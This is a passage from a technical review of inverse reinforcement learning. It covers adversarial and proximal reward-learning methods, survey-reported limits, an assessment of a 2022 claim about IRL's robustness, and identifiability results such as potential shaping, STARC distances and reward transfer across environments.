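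On ordinary imitation tasks, without transfer, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well with rewards that could depend on the action. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state had helped AIRL with transfer, but it lowered AIRL's imitation score on Half-Cheetah, a running task, from 1,839.8 to 891.9.

### Atari games

In 2018, Tucker and colleagues tried to extend AIRL to video games. Reinforcement learning with a known reward already outperformed humans on 70% of Atari games, but no IRL method had reached human level on any of them. One difficulty was the size of the input, since an Atari state consists of 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a difficult simulated humanoid task. Game rewards also change abruptly, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. Experts may also dodge an obstacle by swerving left on one occasion and right on another. A learner that gives both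 directions similar rewards may not commit to either and crash as a result.

The researchers gave AIRL image-processing networks and eight demonstrations from an expert program trained on the true reward. On Enduro, a racing game, this version scored zero, the same as random play. They then trained the discriminator on samples from several past policies, kept the average and spread of the reward fixed, and compressed the images. The improved versions scored some points, while the expert scored over 400. Their cars accelerated and stayed on the road but did not avoid other vehicles. On Catcher, a much simpler game of catching falling blocks, the best versions came close to the expert.

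*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes the Atari attempt as unsuccessful despite near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. That result is now out of date for imitation, since IQ-Learn and the Bayesian method QVIRL both play Pong and Space Invaders well. All of these results are about game scores, not whether the learned reward was right.

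### Training a new policy on the learned reward

AIRL trains its reward and policy together. A more demanding test of the reward is to discard that policy and train a new one on the finished reward. *EvIL* (2024) reports that rewards from conventional IRL methods consistently fail this test on simulated control tasks, even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. One plausible reason is that, during joint training, the reward only has to improve the current policy. A new policy starts out behaving differently and may visit states where the reward was never corrected. *EvIL* improves retraining by making small changes to existing methods and searching for a shaping term that speeds up learning.

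Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned rewards from noise-free demonstrations and then trained policies on those rewards with noise added to the controls. Their method, RHIRL, plans only a short way ahead from each point in the task. They compared it with AIRL and with f-IRL, which matches how often the expert visits each state. The table gives scores for a two-legged robot as percentages of the expert's noise-free score. The first row, calculated from the expert's scores elsewhere in the paper, shows how much the noise alone lowers the expert's score.

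| | No noise | Mild noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 90% | 72% |
| RHIRL | 99% | 80% | 69% |
| f-IRL | 99% | 60% | 22% |
| AIRL | 0% | 28% | 36% |

Without noise, RHIRL and f-IRL imitated the expert equally well, but under high noise their rewards gave very different results, which imitation scores alone would not have revealed. On a four-legged robot, RHIRL's score fell to 15% under high noise, but the expert's score fell to 4%, so the noise explains most of the drop. On a car-racing game with raw images as input, RHIRL reached only 40% of the expert's score even without noise, f-IRL reached 9%, and AIRL scored zero.

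AIRL scored zero on the two-legged robot, although its early results on other robots were good. Xu and colleagues gave every task a fixed length, which may have made the tests harder. In many simulators, a run ends when the robot falls over. Gleave and Toyer explain that a constant positive reward for each step can then be enough to produce hopping that looks competent. Some network designs always produce positive rewards, so a method that uses one may appear to solve such a task whatever it has learned. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend fixed-length tasks.

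### Proximal reward optimisation

Training against a discriminator is often unstable because each network's target keeps moving. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, avoid the discriminator and limit how far the reward can change in one step. They prove that

L(new) ≥ L_old(new) − C·ε

where L(new) is the likelihood of the expert's behaviour under the new reward and ε is the largest change in reward for any state and action. L_old(new) is an approximation that uses the policy for the old reward, so the learner can calculate it without replanning. If the learner always chooses the reward that maximises the right-hand side, the likelihood never falls.

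This guarantee assumes that the learner finds the exact optimal policy for each reward. The constant C grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴ and exceeds 100 million when γ = 0.99. Such a large value would allow only tiny changes. The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with an adjustable penalty and trains the policy only approximately, so it loses the strict guarantee. Even the exact version guarantees only a better fit to the behaviour, which several different rewards may fit equally well.

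Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with 12 other methods on nine simulated tasks, with one expert trajectory for each task except the last in this table:

| Task | Expert | PIRO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen (ten trajectories) | 1,062.5 | 254.0 | 44.1 |

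The paper describes these results as both reward recovery and imitation, but the scores measure only how well the learned policies perform under the true reward. PIRO matches the expert at running, which the best earlier method could already do. It improves considerably on harder tasks but does not solve all of them.

The direct evidence about rewards comes from a 7×7 grid where the true reward is the negative of the distance to a target. A map of PIRO's learned reward closely resembles the true one. Chen and colleagues also tested transfer by adding wind to a simulated lunar landing, and pictures of the flights show mostly successful landings and a few failures. In every test, the simulator's reward is a short formula, even for the humanoid, whose body and movements are complex.

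### Classification and regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats reward recovery separately from imitation. Its method, GenPQR, starts from the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is itself a reward that explains the behaviour under the maximum-entropy model. AIRL's f reaches the same function before the split into g and h. An ordinary classifier can estimate the logarithm by predicting the expert's action in each state.

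To select one reward from the many that fit, the designer has to supply outside information. This might be the reward for doing nothing in each state, or the average reward over several actions. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to estimate u(s, a) = log π(a | s).
2. Choose a reference policy m and state its average reward c(s) in each state. If doing nothing has a reward of zero, m always does nothing and c(s) = 0.
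3. Use repeated regressions to find the Q-function that satisfies Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − c(s) + γ·E[Q(s′, a′)], where m chooses the next action a′.
4. Calculate the reward as R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, b)] + c(s), where m chooses b.

If each route counts as a single action, the walker's 90–10 split gives u = −0.11 for route B and −2.30 for route A. If route A is known to have a reward of −5, route B's reward must be −5 + 2.20 = −2.80. If route A's true reward were −8, route B's would be −5.80, and the walker would behave the same way. The recovered reward is therefore only as reliable as the outside information. The first step is enough for comparing policies in the original environment, because u ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The remaining steps matter when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward.

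The experiments measured reward recovery directly in a synthetic environment with continuous states, a programmed reward and one action whose reward was known to be zero. With 200 trajectories in which that action was rare, GenPQR's estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with the true rewards, compared with 0.46 for DeepPQR, an earlier method based on the same idea. With 2,500 trajectories in which the action was more common, both reached 0.73, so recovery was far from perfect even with correct outside information in an artificial environment.

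Another experiment had 20 actions and added a second dataset, which recorded states and noisy measurements of the reward but not actions. GenPQR's rewards had a mean squared error of 0.21 with 5,000 of these extra trajectories, and 0.44 when it used only the behaviour data and took the zero-reward action as the reference. DeepPQR, which cannot use the extra data, had an error of 2.25.

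## The limits that surveys of the field report

Arora and Doshi first published their survey in 2018, and a revised version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Both versions describe four challenges for every IRL method: inaccurate inference, poor generalisation, sensitivity to prior knowledge, and computation that grows disproportionately with the size of the problem.

Inaccurate inference comes from the degeneracy that Ng and Russell identified. Generalisation is hard because demonstrations usually cover only a fraction of the states, and the learner has to extend the reward to the rest. Users of a method that extrapolates well may be tempted to collect fewer demonstrations, which can make the inferred reward less accurate.

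The prior knowledge consists mainly of the features and the transition probabilities. The 2018 version gives an outdoor navigation example in which a teacher marked a path with a wide detour, although a more direct path always had a lower cost under the planner's features. A learner that assumes an optimal expert still lowers the cost of grass to favor the detour, which changes the routes it plans elsewhere. A different update rule removed this effect in this case, but the features still could not explain the detour.

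Most of the computation goes into repeated planning. Planning time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Larger problems also need more demonstrations to cover them.

Arora and Doshi conclude that existing methods do not scale reasonably beyond a few dozen states or ten actions. This cannot be true of every method they review, since the taxi study had over 300,000 states. They kept the sentence in 2021, although by then their survey also covered adversarial IRL, which had worked on simulated robots with continuous states. In the 2018 version they also make a narrower, more defensible remark that designers still set the features, the prior and the expert's assumed rationality by hand, and that these become hard to tune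 in larger environments.

### Measuring whether a reward is right

Arora and Doshi explain why measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true reward, when the true one is available, is a misleading test. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so two rewards can be far apart and still equivalent. Small differences between rewards can also lead to very different behaviour.

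Comparing policies has a similar weakness, because a difference in a single state may decide whether the task succeeds. If a driving policy matched the expert's everywhere except at one crossing, where the car failed to brake for a pedestrian, it would still look almost perfect in the comparison.

Inverse learning error compares what the two policies achieve:

inverse learning error = ‖V(expert's policy) − V(learned policy)‖

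Here V lists the value of each state, and the true reward determines both lists. The error is zero if the policies are the same or both optimal.

Suppose the walker's true penalties are 1 per step and an extra 3 for mud, and the walker always takes the better route. The table compares three learned rewards by their error at the fork.

| Learned penalties (w1, w2) | Distance from (1, 3) | Error on the original map | Error after the landslide |
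|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 30) | 28.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1.9) | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2.2 | 0 | 1 |

The penalties (10, 30) are furthest from the true values but never cause a mistake. The closest pair, (1, 1.9), sends the walker through the mud on the original map, where the dry route is better. The pair (0, 1) leads to the best route on that map but fails after the landslide lengthens route B, so researchers need to measure the error in more than one environment.

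Inverse learning error also counts an improvement on the expert as an error. The walker who takes the muddy route one day in ten has an average value of −4.1, while a robot that always takes the dry route has −4. The robot's inverse learning error is 0.1, although it does better than the walker.

A greater difficulty is that the calculation requires the true reward and transition probabilities, which researchers have only when they programmed the expert themselves. With real experts, researchers can withhold some demonstrations and count how many of the expert's actions the learned policy reproduces, but this tests the policy only in situations that the demonstrations contain. Arora and Doshi recommended measuring inverse learning error in 2018, but by 2021 they had concluded that no single metric gives a complete evaluation.

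Arora and Doshi report that Choi and Kim observed the learned policy scoring about as well as the expert's policy under the learned reward, but worse under the true one. Evaluating the policy with the learned reward instead of the true one would hide this gap.

### Which limits remained in later surveys

Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, divide the literature into algorithms for the basic problem and extensions that relax its assumptions, for instance by allowing several interacting agents. They consider the algorithms extremely well developed but think the extensions need more work before IRL can be widely useful. They particularly want more model-free methods, which learn from recorded transitions without knowing the transition probabilities. Like Arora and Doshi, they complain that the field has no widely adopted set of test problems like the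 board and video games that gave reinforcement learning common goals and a way to check progress.

Adams and colleagues call finding the expert's "correct" reward difficult if not impossible. They also describe a 2013 comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in which IRL did worse than learning a policy directly when the reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same. IRL clearly did better when the reward was simple or the transition probabilities changed. In 2017 the same researchers found that IRL could do better even with complicated rewards if it had a good representation of the reward and the transitions. The difficulty therefore depended partly on what the designer supplied, which supports Arora and Doshi's concern about prior knowledge.

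In their 2022 primer, Gleave and Toyer distinguish harmless ambiguity in the reward, such as differences in scale, from ambiguity that changes the optimal policy. The policy may change only in states that the expert never visited, in which case the demonstrations cannot reveal the difference. Gleave and Toyer also wrote that Bayesian IRL was difficult to scale and had worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small, discrete MDPs. Bajgar and colleagues have since extended it beyond such environments with their Atari results.

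The surveys of 2025 and 2026 no longer treat the need for hand-made features and known transition probabilities, or the restriction to a few dozen states, as general limits. Rawat and Rust describe neural and model-free methods that avoid all three, and mention a Google Maps project that fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. They also report a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, who used adversarial IRL to estimate readers' rewards from the raw text of serialised fiction. That study still needed the outside assumption that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero.

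Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review a method that learns from third-person videos. A ready-made object detector finds the objects in each frame, and a neural network summarises how they are arranged. The reward depends on how close the current arrangement is to that of the finished task. The method doesn't need features designed for each task, but it assumes that all the experts are doing the same task and that progress towards completing it is what matters.

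Two of the old limits, ambiguity and the cost of planning with many variables, remain prominent. Rawat and Rust name both as foundational challenges that IRL shares with economics, and Gammelli and colleagues still call the problem "inherently ill-posed" in their 2026 textbook. Imperfect experts also remain a concern. The four recent IRL papers in Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's table of challenges deal with third-person video, suboptimal experts, data privacy and efficiency. The table does not list ambiguity, but it records what each paper set out to improve, so the omission does not mean that ambiguity has been solved.

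Methods that handle ambiguity better do not always scale to large problems. Lazzati and Metelli proposed generalising observed behaviour across environments by averaging over the rewards that fit it, but their method works only when a program can list all the states.

### The claim from 2022

In 2022 a participant in a summer course on machine learning and safety posted their final project, a survey of IRL, on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The writer chose to concentrate on influential early work. The newest method the survey explains in detail is maximum-entropy IRL from 2008, and it gives neural networks one sentence. After expressing hope for a cooperative version of the problem, the writer states that the current paradigm of IRL is unable to "(a) robustly apply (b) sufficiently complex rewards in (c) sufficiently complex environments".

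The writer gives no separate argument for this sentence and does not define how complex is "sufficiently" complex. But the rest of the survey lists the assumptions behind the classic methods and summarises the challenges from Arora and Doshi, and these supply most of an argument:

1. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so a learner needs further assumptions to choose one.
2. The classic methods also assume a known environment, complete and reliable observations, an optimal expert and suitable features.
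3. Real agents in real environments often violate almost all of these assumptions.
4. When the assumptions are false, the inferred reward may fail in situations outside the demonstrations.
5. More complex rewards and environments make the assumptions harder to satisfy and the computation more expensive.

The conclusion is that IRL stops being robust beyond some level of complexity.

The fourth step is weaker than the conclusion requires. A method can assume something false and still work, as PolicyWalk did with simulated experts that did not follow its formula. Later methods have also dropped several of the assumptions in the second step, and the writer acknowledges that some have been relaxed, so the claim depends on how much the remaining ones matter.

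Another problem is that the word "sufficiently" is vague. Every method in machine learning has some problems that are too hard for it, so the claim is trivial if it means only that IRL does too. If its defenders can dismiss any success as not complex enough, no evidence can count against it. A fair test needs a level of complexity set in advance, and a reasonable choice is the level of the tasks people actually want IRL for, such as driving in traffic or helping in a house.

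### Three testable questions

"Robustly" in this claim refers to whether a learned reward still works when something changes. Researchers can test this by learning a reward in one environment, changing the environment, training a new policy on the same reward, and calculating the inverse learning error there. They can then repeat the test with an expert whose mistakes differ from those the behavioural model assumes. Consistently small inverse learning errors would count against the claim, provided that nobody chose the changes to suit the method.

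Reports of such a test should also state how many environments the learner saw. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, under the maximum-entropy model, demonstrations from one fixed environment leave a family of possible rewards, and that adding demonstrations from a second, sufficiently different environment can resolve the ambiguity. A learner that fails after seeing only one environment may therefore have failed because it lacked the right data.

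It may also have little to do with complexity. Even on the simple two-route map, a reward that fits perfectly can fail after the landslide, and a map with more routes would rule out some of the wrong rewards. Ambiguity therefore sometimes decreases as environments become more complex, although the claim implies that robustness gets worse.

A test of inverse reinforcement learning on complex rewards should show whether a learner can recover a reward whose important features nobody has listed in advance. A complicated environment such as the simulated humanoid is not enough to test this if the true reward is simple. A stronger test would use a reward with many interacting parts and give the learner only raw input, such as images. Piot and colleagues' results suggest that the test should also compare a policy trained on the learned reward with one learned directly. If the directly learned policy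 does just as well after the environment changes, inferring the reward has not helped the learner adapt to the change.

The difficulty of "complex environments" is partly a matter of computation and data. Success with a practical amount of both, in an environment with many variables, random outcomes and unknown transition probabilities, would be evidence against this limit. The Google Maps project shows that size alone is no longer a barrier. Rawat and Rust report that it improved route quality by 16–24%, but this figure measures the recommendations, not whether the inferred reward would still be valid if the environment changed or the model of the drivers were wrong.

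Because the claim combines all three conditions, successes on separate conditions do not refute it. A counterexample would be a single method that recovers a complicated reward from raw input in a large environment and still performs well after the environment and the expert's mistakes change. To calculate the inverse learning error, researchers would have to program the reward into a simulated expert. Nobody can write down a human expert's reward, so people would have to judge the learner's behaviour in new situations instead.

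## Why behaviour leaves the reward undetermined

The argument behind the 2022 claim begins with ambiguity. If two rewards predict exactly the same behaviour, every demonstration is equally likely under both, and no amount of data can separate them. The reward is then only partially identifiable, meaning that behaviour narrows it down to a set of candidates but not to one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly which rewards belong in this set for the three standard behavioural models, assuming that the learner has the right model and knows the expert's whole policy.

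### Three changes that keep the ranking of policies

The most important change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof that this changes nothing takes one line. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted extra terms are

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γ·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

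Along a trajectory, every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. After n steps, a remainder of γⁿ·Φ(sₙ) is left, which shrinks to zero if γ is below 1. In a task that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero. Every trajectory from the same starting state therefore loses the same amount, and so does every policy. On route A, for example, a bonus of 3 for the first step and a penalty of 3 for the second would cancel out, so we cannot tell from the walker's choices which of the two steps is unpleasant.

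The second change redistributes reward over next states. If an action can lead to several states, the expert's choice depends only on the average reward over them. Raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another does not change behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value.

The third is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

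Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping if the task never ends, but it can change behaviour in a task that ends. For example, a bonus for each step makes route B more attractive because route B has two more steps.

### What each behavioural model hides

| How the expert behaves | Changes the learner cannot detect | What the learner can work out for the same environment |
|---|---|---|
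| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal, using every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Which policies are optimal |
| Optimal, using only some optimal actions | Also changes that create or remove ties | Not even which policies are optimal |

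Shaping lowers every Q-value in state s by Φ(s). The Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between Q-values in the same state, so the action probabilities stay the same. Kang argues similarly that in the maximum-entropy model, adding a constant to every soft Q-value in a state adds the same constant to the state's soft value, so the constants cancel and the action probabilities don't change.

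Scaling the rewards, however, changes the probabilities under both models, as it did for PolicyWalk, so a learner that knows how random the expert is can detect the scaling.

A learner with the right one of these two models therefore finds a reward that ranks every policy in the original environment correctly. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity of these models is unproblematic as long as the reward stays in that environment and the expert really follows the model. (The next section drops the second condition.)

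An optimal expert reveals much less. The learner can choose any value for each state and any positive loss for each wrong action, and some reward will fit. Suppose a third route, C, also leads home. A walker who always takes B does not show whether A or C is worse, whereas one who takes B on 89% of days, A on 10% and C on 1% reveals that A is better than C by ln 10, or about 2.3, if α = 1. The learner needs that information if B closes. If the expert never shows more than one optimal action in each state, the learner cannot rule out that all actions are equally good, so the zero reward still fits.

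### Measuring the difference between two rewards

Ordinary distance is a poor guide to whether two rewards agree, as Arora and Doshi warned. A tiny reward and its negative, for instance, are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances, which ignore all three of the changes above. Their standard version has three steps:

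1. Among all the rewards that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
2. Divide it by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Do the same for the second reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the results.

The value lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. For nontrivial rewards, it is 1 when the rankings are opposite.

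Suppose a walker chooses each day among three routes with true rewards of −5, −4 and −9, and a learner infers −5, −4 and −6. With only one state, shaping can only add the same amount to every route, so step 1 subtracts the average, leaving (1, 2, −3) for the true reward and (0, 1, −1) for the learned one. Dividing each by its length gives (0.27, 0.53, −0.80) and (0, 0.71, −0.71), and the distance is 0.17. Both rewards rank the routes in the same order, but they disagree about mixtures. Taking the second route on three days in four and the third on the fourth day averages −5.25 under the true reward, which is worse than always taking the first route, but −4.5 under the learned reward, which is better.

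STARC distances also limit how much harm a wrong reward can do. Suppose the learned reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. The loss from switching to π₂, measured by the true reward R₁, satisfies

V₁(π₁) − V₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max V₁ − min V₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where d is the STARC distance, the bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies, and U is a constant for the environment. There is a matching lower bound on the worst loss, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for safety. Inverse learning error compares only the policies that the expert and the learner end up with, while a STARC distance covers every switch that the learned reward would recommend. Each STARC distance belongs to one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor, however, and a pair of rewards at distance 0 in one environment may be far apart in another.

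### Changing the environment

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee transfer. If the transition probabilities change by any amount, even in a single state, the rewards that fit the original behaviour always include some at distance 1 from each other in the new environment.

Moving reward between outcomes can leave behaviour unchanged under one set of probabilities but matter greatly under another. Suppose an action leads to either of two places with equal probability. Adding 100 to the reward for one place and subtracting 100 from the other leaves the action's average reward unchanged, so it has no effect on the demonstrations. If the probability of reaching the first place rises to 51%, the same change adds 2 to the average. With a million in place of 100, it adds 20,000, which would outweigh everything else in the reward.

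Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. One reward could give 1 for each of these three moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, and if each gives the opposite values for the corresponding moves to the left, they produce identical behaviour. When the floor is no longer slippery, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

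Changing the discount factor causes the same problem, because shaping terms that cancel under one discount factor may not cancel under another. With γ = 0.9, adding 90 to the reward at one step and subtracting 100 at the next cancel out, since 90 − 0.9·100 = 0. With γ = 0.95, the same two changes add up to 90 − 0.95·100 = −5.

Potential shaping by itself preserves the optimal policies even if the transition probabilities change, because the proof above doesn't depend on them. But many methods use a reward R(s, a) that cannot depend on the next state. Shaping such a reward requires the average of Φ(s′) over next states, which depends on the transition probabilities. If these change, the shaped reward may no longer have the same optimal policies as the original.

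These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible reward, but they do not show that transfer usually fails. The worst examples contain large amounts that happen to cancel, and a learner can exclude such rewards. However, the example of the two routes shows that much less extreme rewards can also conflict.

### The two routes after the landslide

The penalties (1, 4.197) and (−0.879, 0.439) both fit the walker's ten days perfectly under the maximum-entropy model. In the second pair, each step counts as a benefit. The landslide then lengthens the dry road from four steps to six:

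| Penalties (w1, w2) | Value of A | Value of B, four steps | Chance of B | Value of B, six steps | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4.197) | −6.20 | −4.00 | 90% | −6.00 | 55% |
| (−0.879, 0.439) | 1.32 | 3.52 | 90% | 5.27 | 98% |

On the original map, switching from the first pair to the second adds 7.52 to each route, so the two rewards differ only by potential shaping. On the new map, the switch adds 7.52 to route A and 11.27 to route B, which no choice of potentials can produce.

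A robot that always takes the better route would still choose B under either reward. If the dry road were one step longer, the two rewards would lead to different choices, because the mud would then score 0.80 higher under the first reward.

### Demonstrations from several environments

The most direct remedy is to watch the walker after the landslide too. If the walker now takes route B on 55% of days, there are two equations:

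w2 − 2·w1 = 2.197 and w2 − 4·w1 = 0.197

The only solution is w1 = 1 and w2 = 4.197. If the landslide had instead added two dry steps to both routes, the learner would have gained no new information, because the walker would still choose B on 90% of days and the second equation would repeat the first.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that in the maximum-entropy model, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the condition on the environments in terms of shaping. Two environments do not determine the reward if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same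 new reward, since that reward would fit both sets of demonstrations.

The result assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. If the reward also depends on the next state, two environments reveal at most two average rewards for each action, which are too few to determine separate rewards for three or more outcomes.

It also assumes that the reward stays the same. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows demonstrations from several experts but requires them all to share one reward. If the landslide made the walker more anxious about steep paths, or if a second walker minded mud less, the equations above would combine two sets of preferences.

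Some applications need the reward for only one new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) as giving guarantees for this case, provided the original data cover the situations that will arise in the new environment.

If experimenters can easily alter the environment, for instance by changing the friction of an object that a robot has to move, the learner can also choose where to watch the expert. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much the expert's policy in each environment would change if the reward moved slightly in each direction. Demonstrations in an environment give no information about directions that leave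 the policy there unchanged, such as shaping. The learner requests the next demonstration in the environment where it would give the most information about the directions that are still uncertain.

In one experiment, the researchers generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the learner's worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. The first column below covers sets in which rewards transferred about equally badly between all pairs of training environments, and the second covers sets in which some pairs were much more alike than others. Losses are in hundredths.

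| Method | Uniformly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When demonstrations came from only one environment, inferring a reward and replanning did worse than copying the expert, which weakens the usual argument for IRL. Using varied environments made a far larger difference than which ones were chosen, at least in the first column.

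In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, active choice without the initial cycle was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as cycling was after 100. It often chose mazes in which every goal was walled off. With no goal to aim for, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good.

The theory guarantees that the loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but only across the available environments. In any other environment, directions of the reward that none of the available environments reveal add an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. The guarantees also assume that the learner knows how random the expert is.

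### Assumptions that narrow the set

When only one environment is available, the learner can make up for the missing information by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Kang shows that, under the maximum-entropy model, this assumption determines the reward up to a constant if and only if no non-constant potential produces a shaping term that is the same for every action in a given state. The chessboard grid from the discussion of AIRL does not meet this condition. Every move changes the colour of the agent's square, so if white squares have a potential of 1 and black squares −1, the shaping term is −(1 + γ) on white squares and 1 + γ on black ones, whatever the agent does. The demonstrations therefore cannot be used to tell whether the agent likes black squares. Even when the condition holds, a reward that ignores actions cannot represent the effort or risk of an action.

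Economists more often use a normalising condition of the kind that GenPQR relies on, such as fixing the reward of one action in every state. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is enough, and Kang gives a short derivation. Suppose action a₀ always has a reward of zero. Its soft Q-value is then γ·E[V(s′)], and under the maximum-entropy model it also equals V(s) + log π(a₀ | s). Setting the two equal gives

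V(s) = γ·E[V(s′)] − log π(a₀ | s)

where s′ is the state that follows a₀. The expert's policy and the transition probabilities determine everything in this equation except V, and it has exactly one solution. The reward of any other action is then V(s) + log π(a | s) − γ·E[V(s′)], where s′ now follows that action.

Kang calls the condition a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right for the original environment, but in a new one the forecast can depend on the value the designer chooses. If the designer sets the reward for a dry step to −1, the walker's data imply penalties of (1, 4.197) and a 55% chance of route B after the landslide. If the designer sets it to zero, the data imply penalties of (0, 2.197) and the forecast stays at 90%.

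A third assumption is that the reward is simple. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to rewards that change over time, where the ambiguity is worse because the potentials can differ at every time step. Their first method looks for the reward with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes and runs in a reasonable time. The second method looks for a reward built from as few features as possible, without being given the features in advance.

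Both versions can help only if the true reward is simple in the chosen sense. The first also guarantees only the number of changes, not the reward within each period. If several constant rewards fit a period, the algorithm picks one of them.

### Keeping the whole set

Instead of choosing one reward, a learner can also report the feasible set, which is every reward that fits the behaviour. For the walker, this set is the line w2 = 2·w1 + 2.197. After the landslide, route B's advantage is 2.197 − 2·w1. If the penalty for a step lies between 0 and 2, the learner can only narrow the chance of route B to between 90% and 14%, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

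A robot still has to pick a route. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing methods into three groups. The first picks an arbitrary reward from the set and treats it as the right one, the second minimises the worst possible loss, and the third minimises the average loss. The last two need a limit on the size of the rewards, and that limit can change which route they select. If w1 is between 0 and 2, route B has the smaller worst-case loss (1.80 against 2.20) and an average advantage of 0.20. If w1 can be as high as 3, both methods select the route through the mud.

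The usual way to average rewards treats all rewards within a box, such as −1 to 1 in every state, as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies, because they are optimal for a larger share of the box than others. They replace the box with limits on the values and on the losses from each action, chosen so that every policy is optimal for an equal share of the rewards. The centre of the feasible set then has a simple formula. For an optimal expert, it assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 to the other actions there. For a maximum-entropy expert, it is log π(a | s), where π is the expert's policy.

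Planning with this centre gives an optimal policy in the original environment, but in a new one it mostly repeats the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a 10×10 grid where each action moved the agent in the opposite direction from before, and the planned policy still chose the same actions as the expert. Averaging evenly over everything the learner does not know thus leads back to imitation. Adapting to new environments, which was the reason for inferring a reward, requires further data or assumptions.

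### Does complexity make the ambiguity worse?

In a given environment, under the maximum-entropy or Boltzmann model, the ambiguity is the same for every reward. The same shaping and redistribution terms leave behaviour unchanged whether they are added to a one-line reward or to one with a thousand interacting parts. If the reward depends on the state and action, shaping leaves one free number per state. With ten actions in each state, that is a tenth of the numbers in the reward.

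*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for the maximum-entropy model from finite tables to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. Demonstrations in a fixed environment still determine the reward only up to shaping and changes to its values in states the expert has no chance of reaching.

Complexity affects the learner's ability to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. Suppose the true reward is 1 at a goal and 0 everywhere else. Shaping it with an arbitrary potential gives every state its own number, and a learner that prefers simple rewards would correctly reject the result. If the true reward already gives every state a different number, the shaped versions look no more complicated than the original, so the learner can't use simplicity to tell them apart. It may even favour a simpler reward that is wrong. Skalse and Abate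 note that fitting a simple reward can lead to one close to the truth with high probability, but only if the true reward is probably simple and the simple rewards that fit the behaviour are close to one another.

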